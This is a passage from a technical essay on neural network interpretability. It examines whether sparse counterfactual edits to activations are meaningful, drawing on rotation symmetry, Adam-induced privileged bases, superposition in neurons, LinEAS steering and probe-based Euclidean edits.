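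The basis in this proof depends on the edit. If the axes are fixed beforehand, only edits along one of those $m$ perpendicular directions change a single coordinate, and the count becomes informative. One such basis can't have an axis along each of several probe directions unless those directions are perpendicular, and it can't have an axis for every concept if the network has more concept directions than dimensions. So the count is useful if there is a reason, independent of the edit, to use particular axes. The network's own coordinates are the obvious candidates.

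### Rotating a transformer

The choice of coordinates in the residual stream is largely arbitrary. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that we can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the network will still compute exactly the same function.

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replace every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, with a version that writes rotated vectors, and every matrix that reads from it, including the final output layer, with one that undoes the rotation first:

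$$W_{\text{write}} \to Q\, W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\, Q^\top.$$

The residual stream now holds $Qh$ instead of $h$. When a layer reads it, the rotation cancels, because $W_{\text{read}} Q^\top Q h = W_{\text{read}} h$. The attention heads and neurons therefore receive the same inputs as before and compute the same result $z$. Adding $z$ back to the stream gives $Qh + Q W_{\text{write}} z = Q(h + W_{\text{write}} z)$, which is the original sum rotated by $Q$. This repeats at every layer until the output matrix removes the rotation.

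The argument has to get past one more operation. Transformers normalise the activation before each layer reads it, and the symmetry holds only if rotating and then normalising gives the same vector as normalising and then rotating. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two usual methods, divides a vector by its overall size. Rotation doesn't change the size, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q \, \text{RMSNorm}(h).$$

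In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which would break this equality. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to help store models in 4-bit numbers, therefore moves these scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating.

LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction whose coordinates are all equal, so the network can no longer be rotated arbitrarily. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this problem by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream and the scales into the matrices that read from it. The result is an RMSNorm network that has the same outputs and can be rotated freely.

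Elhage and colleagues tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter transformer with a version of RMSNorm with a single shared scale. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, which changed it by far less than retraining with a different random seed does. Ashkboos and colleagues used the symmetry to rotate each layer's activations onto the directions in which they vary most, and then deleted the coordinates that vary least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their tests.

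An edit $\delta$ to one residual coordinate in the original network corresponds to the edit $Q\delta$ in the rotated copy, which usually changes every coordinate. The two networks give the same output for every input, whether both are edited or neither is. The number of edited residual coordinates therefore depends on how the weights are written down, not on the function they compute.

### What separately trained networks have in common

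*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests whether networks trained from different random seeds settle on the same axes, using nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m.

McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one run, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. The SAE failed to transfer. Its explained variance, averaged across runs, ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onward. For each pair of runs and each layer, McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that brought the two sets of activations closest together. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

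The rotations looked random. They were hardly closer to a reordering of the coordinates than a random rotation would be. If the runs had used the same axes in a different order, the rotations would have been much closer to a reordering.

However, the recovered explained variance is weaker evidence than it seems. In a much smaller model, McCann fed an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE still explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance. A good reconstruction after rotation may therefore show only that the main directions of variation now line up. Individual latents matched less well. Across the Pythia runs, the correlation between a latent's values in two runs averaged 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer.

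Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs trained separately on different runs had very similar decoder directions without any correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches at intermediate layers. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree and only the encoders read from rotated axes. But rotating the activations should rotate the decoder directions too, and the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2.

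The failed transfer shows that coordinates don't match across runs, so coordinate 17 in one Pythia model has no particular connection with coordinate 17 in another. If the smallest edit in one run changes coordinates 17 and 203, the equivalent edit in a second run will probably change nearly all 512.

A single trained network could still have special axes, since two networks could each have their own, pointing in different directions. The comparison with reorderings could also miss a few shared axes, because five perfectly matched coordinates would reduce the distance McCann measured by less than 1%.

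Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that the axes matter in the image classifiers they studied but differ between training runs. In a trained network, they randomly rotated the values going into one layer's nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and repeating this layer by layer hurt accuracy about as much as leaving those layers untrained. Even the best pairing they found between the neurons of two separately trained networks was far from a perfect match, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved it.

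In the residual stream, which has no such function, the choice of axes seems to make little difference to how well a model works. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of GPT-2 Small with a penalty that pushed the early and middle layers to keep their coordinates uncorrelated in a basis drawn at random beforehand. The models came to use that basis and did as well as ordinary ones on language tests. Oskin found a more stable reference in the directions from which the output layer reads each token's score, which were consistent across separately trained models. But there is one such direction for each of the 50,257 tokens, far too many to serve as axes in a 768-dimensional space.

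### Preferred axes and the Adam optimiser

Trained transformers have privileged bases, which are sets of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from others. Neurons have one because of their nonlinear function. The residual stream should not have one, but in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If a large component of the activation pointed in a random direction, each coordinate would hold only about 3% of its magnitude, so a few coordinates should not stand out like this.

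To measure the effect without a cut-off for "extreme", Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis. For an activation with coordinates $h_i$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of } (h_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (h_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and an activation made up of components in random directions should have the same kurtosis on average. If a single coordinate out of 512 held the whole activation, the kurtosis would be about 510. The model's activations had a kurtosis well above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were specific to the original axes.

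They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a rotation-equivariant RMSNorm did not remove them. Rounding errors also seemed unlikely, since models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers learned equally well. That left Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, as the main suspected cause.

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this makes all the updates about equal in size. If the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (1, 0) and Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Adam's direction therefore depends on the axes, while plain gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) in both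 cases.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that reordering coordinates and flipping their signs are the only changes of axes that don't affect Adam. Singh tested this inside attention heads, where rotating a head's query and key weights together doesn't change what the head computes. Two copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

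The most direct test is to train the same model with a different optimiser. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal distribution's value of 3 with Adam, but stayed at about 3 with stochastic gradient descent, which needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

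In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) got similar results on a version of GPT-2. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. The gradient descent model predicted text worse than the others, so its lack of outliers might have been a side effect of poor training. They built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam on randomly rotated gradients, to combine Adam's speed with the more even activations of gradient descent. OrthoAdam and a small change to attention together reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse, so a well-trained model need not have outliers.

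The preferred axes may thus depend on current training practice. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that also works in rotated coordinates, and reports training language models about 1.3 times as efficiently as with AdamW, a common version of Adam. If optimisers like this replace Adam, future models could have different or weaker preferred axes.

### Do the preferred axes carry meaning?

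Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't represent anything, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) suggests instead that some coordinates may be channels through which layers communicate. These coordinates, such as coordinate 1512 in LLaMA-2-7B, stand out in the attention weights of nearly every layer.

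Many outliers have a function, at least in the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 outlier coordinates among the 5,120 in Pythia-12B. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while doing the same to 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. With only the outliers left, the model mostly predicted very common tokens such as "the" and "a". Macocco and colleagues conclude that these coordinates push the model towards frequent tokens, which is a sensible default. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

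These findings are compatible with Kaul's suspicion. A coordinate that is large for almost every input carries little information about any one of them, but it can still raise the scores of common words. It would be a poor target for a counterfactual edit. Editing one such outlier would count as very sparse and might well change the next token, but only by disturbing a general preference for common words.

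De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested all the coordinates in 12 language models from six families. To compare two models, they gave both the same 627 sentences, paired each coordinate of one with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference to the correlations.

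Randomly rotating the axes made a small difference. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in every pair. The same method gave similar results when linguistic properties replaced the second model. Rotation lowered the average correlation by 0.018 for whether a sentence is grammatical, and by 0.054 for how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses.

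This preference is mostly learned. In pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. An effect of that size could easily be consistent with McCann's result that the rotation between two runs looks random.

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes for the linguistic properties. In every model, the probe weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original axes than after random rotations. This gives L1 some justification, because the smallest L1 edit gets smaller as the largest weight grows. The justification is modest, though, because a rotation fitted to match single coordinates to the properties did far better than the original axes. One rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as separate rotations for each, so every model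 has a set of axes much better suited to these properties than its own coordinates. Finding those axes required labelled examples of the properties.

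## Editing a few neurons that each serve several concepts

An edit to a few feed-forward neurons may involve many concepts, because one neuron can carry information about several. Counting coordinates should still make at least as much sense for these neurons as anywhere else in a network, because their nonlinear functions fix the axes. The number of neurons edited therefore doesn't depend on how the weights are written down.

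### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition, the storing of more concepts than a layer has dimensions, makes neurons polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts) because there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with a rotation.

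If each of two concepts has its own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back would recover the original ones exactly.

A concept's readout is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. Adding (0.71, 0.71) to the activation raises the first readout by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding (0.71, 0) changes only one neuron, but it raises the first readout by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. So changing one readout without affecting the other requires editing both neurons.

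Here, at least, an edit to one concept exists. Adding a third concept can rule it out.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Put three concept directions 120° apart in the same two neurons:

$$w_1 = (1,\; 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\; \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\; -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Raising the first neuron's activation by 1 changes the three concept readouts by 1, −½ and −½, so even the sparsest possible edit, to a single neuron, changes all three concepts.

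No cleverer edit avoids the problem. The three directions add up to (0, 0), so for any edit $\delta$ the three changes $w_1 \cdot \delta$, $w_2 \cdot \delta$ and $w_3 \cdot \delta$ add up to zero. If one readout rises, at least one of the others must fall. The best that an edit can do is to hold one of them still:

| Edit | Change in neurons | Change in readouts 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit that raises concept 1 by 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ |
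| Smallest L2 edit that raises concept 2 by 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ |
| Smallest L1 edit that raises concept 2 by 1 | (0, 1.15) | 0, 1, −1 |

For concept 2, the L1 edit changes one neuron and doesn't affect concept 1, but it lowers concept 3 by as much as it raises concept 2. The L2 edit changes both neurons and affects all three concepts, but each of its side effects is smaller than the L1 edit's. Counting the changed neurons doesn't show which edit is cleaner, because that depends on whether one large side effect is worse than two moderate ones.

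The same thing can happen in a layer of any size. An edit leaves a concept's readout unchanged only if it is perpendicular to that concept's direction. To change one concept alone, the edit must be perpendicular to the directions of all the others. If those directions span the layer's activation space, only the zero edit meets this condition, so the concept can't be changed alone.

The side effects can be individually tiny, though. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the overlap between $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions:

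$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

Dividing by $d$ gives an average of at least $(d-m)/m$ per concept. For the three directions above, this is ½, which matches the two side effects of −½, since their squares add up to ¼ + ¼ = ½. If a layer of Pythia-70M, which has 2,048 neurons, held 4,096 concepts, the average would be at least 1. Moving a typical concept by 1 along its own direction would then change the other 4,095 by amounts whose squares add up to about 1. If these changes were equal in size, each would be only about 0.016.

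### When the side effects disappear

A later nonlinear step can remove some of this interference. Shi and colleagues pass the readout from each of the three directions through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. If only concept 1 is active, the readouts of 1, −½ and −½ become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values.

That seems to rescue the one-neuron edit, but only for some starting points. Here is what happens when we raise the first neuron by 1 and read the concepts through the ReLU:

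| Concepts already active | Readouts before | Readouts after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Concept 2 | 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Concepts 2 and 3 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the edit switches on only concept 1. In the last row, the same edit erases the other two concepts and doesn't switch on concept 1. The resulting activation is (0, 0), the same as when no concept is active, so no later computation could distinguish the two cases.

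Editing one neuron can therefore change one concept on one input and two or three on another, depending on which other concepts are present.

### Why training would produce this

Sharing neurons between concepts can reduce errors when the concepts are rare. Suppose a single neuron has to store two yes-or-no concepts, each present with probability $p$ independently of the other. If the network stores the first and ignores the second, it is wrong about the second with probability $p$. If instead the first concept pushes the neuron to 1 and the second pushes it to −1, the network fails only when both are present and cancel out. It then gets both wrong, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors whenever $p$ is below ½, and far fewer when the concepts are rare.

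*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training produces such arrangements. Small networks were trained to compress five made-up features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Other toy models in the paper arranged features in triangles like the one above.

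These hidden layers have no nonlinear function, so the experiment is mainly about how concepts can share storage. Elhage and colleagues also got small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, but warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

### How many neurons does a probe need?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most $k$ nonzero weights. The smallest edit that gives such a probe a desired output therefore changes at most $k$ neurons.

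Choosing the best $k$ neurons out of thousands is NP-hard. For small $k$, the researchers could use a provably optimal algorithm. Otherwise they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and trained again, working down from 256 neurons to one. They did this for more than 100 concepts, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

The number of neurons needed varied enormously:

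| Concept | Neurons | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Text in French | 1 | Also responds to French names in other languages |
| Code in the language Go | 1 | Many code neurons go quiet inside comments |
| The phrase "social security" | 3 | Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases |
| False statements | About 1,024 for 90% accuracy | The probe may detect surprise, not falsehood |

French is the best case for a one-neuron edit. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero in the smallest model, its loss on French text rose by 8%, while its loss on other languages barely changed. But in the largest model, the same kind of edit raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. A neuron can be an excellent indicator of French even if the model doesn't depend on it much. Similarly, switching off a neuron that indicated a person's occupation or gender hardly affected the model's answers about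 that person.

"Social security" is closer to the three-direction example. The researchers found many single neurons that distinguished a given compound word from phrases sharing one of its two words. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many other things. One of them, in the smallest model, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most, it responded to part of a German word, so anyone who looked only at those passages would have concluded that it detects German.

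Summing the activations of three such neurons can detect the phrase "social security". Many phrases strongly activate one of the three, but "social security" activates all of them, and the sum separated it almost perfectly from every other phrase in the data. Editing the activation is still a problem, because raising the three neurons to add the phrase would also raise part of the signal for everything else they respond to.

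Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, though not for every concept. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. An edit to "capitals" would then have to change more neurons in the larger model.

The neuron axes did matter, because for compound words the best single neurons predicted the concept better than the best directions in a random basis. Counting neurons is therefore less arbitrary than counting coordinates of the residual stream, although the number of neurons edited is still not the number of concepts changed.

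### What nobody has measured

Gurnee and colleagues regarded the three-neuron pattern as superposition in a real language model. They also argued that there must be more concepts than neurons, since GPT-3 probably represents more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a count of concepts. Three neurons could also jointly detect a concept because it combines three simpler ones, as "living female footballer" combines "living", "female" and "footballer".

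Shi and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 and found it still open. Experiments with toy models show that sharing dimensions between concepts can benefit a network. But Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons also form in small networks with enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Random starting weights can put two concepts on the same neuron, and training may then leave them there. How much each cause contributes in a trained language model is unknown.

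To demonstrate superposition directly, researchers would have to specify the concepts, the type of decoder allowed, and how accurately it must recover each concept, and then recover more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no such measurement for a trained network.

If a polysemantic neuron results from a rotation, we can edit one concept alone by changing a few extra neurons. If it results from superposition, such an edit may be impossible, however many neurons we change. We can't tell which case we are in by looking at what the neuron responds to.

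A common theme among the sentences that most activate a neuron may not show that the neuron is special. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model. Annotators read the sentences that most activated each of several coordinates and random directions, and looked for a common theme in each set. They found one in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions.

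### Letting a penalty choose the neurons

An alternative is to ignore what individual neurons mean and let an optimiser choose which ones to edit. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this with LinEAS, a method they describe in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. In one experiment, they gave the method 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to try to make language models produce less toxic text.

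LinEAS rescales and shifts each coordinate separately:

$$z_i \;\to\; \omega_i z_i + b_i.$$

A coordinate with $\omega_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$ stays as it was. Training adjusts these numbers in all the chosen layers together, so that the edited activations on toxic sentences have the same distribution, coordinate by coordinate, as the unedited activations on non-toxic ones. The penalty for editing is

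$$\gamma \sum_\ell \Big[ \lambda_1 \big(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_1 + \lVert b_\ell \rVert_1\big) + \lambda_G \sqrt{d_\ell}\, \big(\lVert \omega_\ell - 1 \rVert_2 + \lVert b_\ell \rVert_2\big) \Big],$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and $d_\ell$ is the number of coordinates in each. The L1 part removes individual coordinates from the edit. The other part uses L2 without squaring it, which makes it worthwhile to drop a whole layer instead of leaving many small changes in it. A larger $\gamma$ leaves fewer coordinates edited.

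The training procedure produces exact zeros. After each step, it moves every shift $b_i$ towards 0 and every scale $\omega_i$ towards 1 by a fixed amount, stopping at 0 or 1 if the move would overshoot. If this amount is 0.01, a shift of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and a shift of 0.008 becomes 0. The group part then shrinks whatever is left in each layer.

On Qwen-7B, editing every coordinate in the chosen layers had these effects:

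| Measure | Original model | All coordinates edited |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, RealToxicityPrompts | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Toxic completions, a harder set of prompts | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 10.67 | 10.83 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 74.3 | 73.6 |

Rodríguez and colleagues then increased the penalty until only about 1% of the coordinates were edited, or roughly 1,000 out of 100,000. Toxicity stayed about as low as with the full edit, and perplexity and the MMLU score were both better than with the full edit, so evidently most of the full edit was unnecessary and some of it was harmful.

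This is good evidence that a sparse edit can control a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about neurons. Rodríguez and colleagues call the outputs of normalisation layers neurons, but these outputs have no nonlinear function of their own. The number of coordinates edited therefore depends on the choice of axes, as it does in the residual stream.

The edit also differs from a counterfactual in the usual sense. LinEAS learns one rule and applies it to every input, so the 1% is the share of coordinates that the rule changes, not the smallest share that would have been enough to change a particular sentence.

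The results also don't show that the edit changed only toxicity. The training objective matches every difference between the two sets of sentences, including accidental differences in topic or tone. The penalty applies to each coordinate that changes, whatever that coordinate represents. In the three-direction example, it would apply to the one neuron but not to the two concepts that moved along with the intended one. Perplexity and MMLU would reveal broad damage, but a model could keep its scores on both and still become more formal or less likely to discuss violence. Detecting such changes would require choosing the concepts in advance and measuring them before and after the edit.

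Another experiment comes closer to testing for interference. Rodríguez and colleagues learned separate edits for five concepts, such as "night" and "elephant", in Gemma2-2B, and then applied them two at a time. Without a sparsity penalty, a single edit produced its concept in 73% of the generated texts, so two edits that worked independently should have produced both concepts in about half. Both appeared in 16%, and adding the penalty raised this only to 19%. Some of the shortfall may not come from the edits, since prompting the model to include both concepts worked just 17% of the time.

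## The smallest Euclidean edit that satisfies a concept probe

We can measure an edit by its length, usually the L2 norm, instead of by the number of neurons it changes. To do this, we train a probe for each concept of interest and look for the shortest edit that makes the probes produce the desired outputs.

### Correcting a classifier through its activations

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted doctors to be able to correct an image classifier in terms they already use. A concept bottleneck model allows this by design. It predicts a list of concepts and bases its answer on that list alone, so a doctor who sees that it has missed a fracture can change that entry and get a new answer. An ordinary network has no such list, so Laguna and colleagues add one with a probe:

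1. They train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the activation $z$ at one layer, using a small set of labelled examples.
2. For a new image, the user specifies the concept values $c'$, and a search finds the edited activation $z'$ that minimises

$$\lambda \, \mathcal{L}\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

3. The rest of the network runs on $z'$ and produces a new answer.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's outputs are from $c'$, and $d$ is Euclidean distance. In one example, a classifier misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes its prediction to grizzly bear.

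This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues applied to a hidden layer, except that Laguna and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed, at 0.8 in their main experiments, instead of raising it step by step. The edit can therefore stop before the probe's predictions fully match the concept values the user specified.

For one yes-or-no concept and a linear probe with direction $w$, we can work out where it stops. If the probe currently gives the concept probability $p$, a small step along $w$ reduces the loss term by $\lambda(1-p)\lVert w \rVert_2$ per unit of distance and increases the distance term by 1. These balance at

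$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda \lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a weight vector of length 5, the edit stops at a probability of 0.75. With $\lambda = 3.2$, it continues to about 0.94. If the probability is already above the stopping point, the optimal edit is zero.

### Why there is no sparsity term

Laguna and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because researchers often use it to compare activations. They don't say why they left out sparsity, but their comparison with an earlier method by Abid and colleagues (2022) suggests a reason. In that method, the user specifies the class the network should predict, and the search has to find which concepts would produce it:

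$$\min_{a} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(z + aC),\, y'\big) + \alpha \lVert a \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_2.$$

Here $g$ is the rest of the network, $y'$ is the desired class, the rows of $C$ are concept directions, and $a$ lists how much of each to add. The L1 term keeps the list of concepts short, which matters because the list is the explanation. In Laguna's setting the user has already chosen the concepts, so there is no list to shorten. A sparsity term could still limit how many coordinates change, but individual coordinates don't correspond to named concepts.

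The method discourages changes to other concepts, but only those with a probe. In the main experiments, the researchers construct $c'$ by taking the probe's predictions and replacing a random subset with the true values. The other entries keep their predicted values, so the loss increases if the edit changes those predictions.

Laguna and colleagues also tried cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between $z$ and $z'$. It depends only on direction, so the distance between (1, 1) and (3, 3) is zero. On synthetic data and animal photographs, edits to the original networks helped visibly less than with Euclidean distance, and on the photographs they made the classifier slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the right distance depends on the network's activation space.

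### Effective edits can be unusual activations

Across five values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 3.2, larger values made the edits more effective on both the synthetic data and the animal photographs, but also produced less typical activations. Laguna and colleagues plotted the synthetic-data activations before and after editing, along the two directions in which they vary most. The edited activations mostly stayed among the originals with $\lambda = 0.2$, but many lay outside the originals' range with $\lambda = 0.4$.

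The researchers used twice that value in the main experiments, picking it as an average case without tuning it. So at least on the synthetic data, the edits behind the main results probably produced many activations that the network would not normally compute. The plot can't establish that the smaller value avoids this problem, because it covers only two directions in a layer of 256 coordinates.

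### Animal photographs and chest X-rays

Laguna and colleagues tested the edits by supplying true concept values and checking whether the network's final answers improved. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The animal dataset has 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with 85 attributes as concepts. A linear probe predicted these attributes with an average AUROC of 0.991, and the edits improved the original network's answers. This was an easy test, because all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, and knowing all 85 is almost enough to identify the species without the photograph.

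The X-ray classifier predicted whether an image showed any medical finding. The 13 concepts included fracture, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Their true values should have been very informative, since a fracture, for example, is itself a finding. Yet editing the original network did not improve its predictions on either 54,276 X-rays from a Boston hospital or a second dataset from Stanford.

Laguna and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not rely much on these concepts. The probe could also be at fault, since its average AUROC on the Boston X-rays was only 0.743. An edit that satisfies a poor pneumonia probe may have little to do with pneumonia.

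They then fine-tuned the network to respond to the edits. During this training, they set a random half of the concepts to their true values, edited the activation to match, and adjusted the later layers to give the right final answer. The results with each type of probe were:

| Data | Original network, linear probe | Original network, nonlinear probe | Fine-tuned network, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
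| Animal photographs | Edits helped | Edits helped more | Better than a concept bottleneck model |
| Chest X-rays | Edits did not help | Not tested | Better than a concept bottleneck model |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, also beat the linear probe on the synthetic data. It might have made the X-ray edits work, but nobody has tested this.

Fine-tuning did not change the earlier layers or the probe, so the edit for a given X-ray and set of requested concepts is the same before and after fine-tuning. Its length and its effect on the probe are also the same, but only the fine-tuned network responds well to it. The success after fine-tuning is only weak evidence of how the original network represented disease, because the later layers had learned to respond to these particular edits.

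### Several linear probes at once

With linear probes and exact targets, we can replace the search with a formula. Let the rows of a matrix $W$ be the probe directions, and let $\rho$ list the desired changes in their scores. We want the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies $W\delta = \rho$.

Any part of $\delta$ perpendicular to every probe direction adds length without changing a score, so the shortest edit must be a combination of the probe directions, $\delta = W^\top \mu$. Substituting this into the condition gives $WW^\top \mu = \rho$. If no probe direction is a combination of the others, we can solve for $\mu$:

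$$\delta = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} \rho.$$

The matrix that multiplies $\rho$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. With a single probe, the formula reduces to the earlier edit, $\rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert_2^2$.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the probe direction for "has wings" is (1, 0), and the one for "can fly" is (0.8, 0.6). The directions are similar, as we might expect for concepts that usually occur together. Here are the shortest edits for three different requests:

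| Request | Edit | Change in "has wings", "can fly" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "has wings" by 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.8 | 1 |
| Raise "has wings" by 1 and hold "can fly" fixed | (1, −1.33) | 1, 0 | 1.67 |
| Raise both by 1 | (1, 0.33) | 1, 1 | 1.05 |

The shortest edit that adds wings also adds most of the ability to fly. Adding wings alone, as for a penguin, takes an edit two-thirds longer, which is longer even than the edit that fully raises both concepts. The shortest edit for one concept may therefore change others.

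Changing one concept's score without changing another's takes a larger edit when their probe directions are more closely aligned. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, the smallest edit that raises one score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged has length $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. This length is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5, 1.67 for 0.8 and 7.1 for 0.99. When the two directions are nearly parallel, the edit depends on the small difference between them, which may be mostly estimation error.

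The formula also protects only the concepts in $W$. If nobody trained a probe for "has feathers", an edit that holds "can fly" fixed could still change it. Adding probes helps until their directions fill the space, as the three concepts in two neurons did. After that, some requested edits have no exact solution.

Laguna's objective softens these demands. If we replace both of its terms with squared errors, the solution becomes

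$$\delta = W^\top \left(WW^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} \rho,$$

which approaches the pseudoinverse edit as $\lambda$ grows. For the penguin request with $\lambda = 10$, the edit is (0.81, −0.84). It raises "has wings" by 0.81 instead of 1 and lets "can fly" rise by 0.14, in exchange for reducing the length from 1.67 to 1.17.

### Satisfying the probe without the concept

The shortest edit that moves an activation to a linear probe's decision boundary is also the smallest adversarial perturbation of that probe, apart from the tiny extra step needed to cross the boundary. The goal in both cases is to find the nearest point that the probe classifies differently, and that point doesn't have to resemble a real example of the new class.

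Even the best linear probe can have this problem. Suppose the activations of striped animals average (2, 0.2) and those of plain animals average (−2, −0.2). Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The group averages differ by two standard deviations in each coordinate, so the coordinates are equally informative. If the variation is normally distributed and the groups are equally common, the best linear probe has weights (1, 10). It gives the average striped animal a score of 4 and the average plain animal a score of −4.

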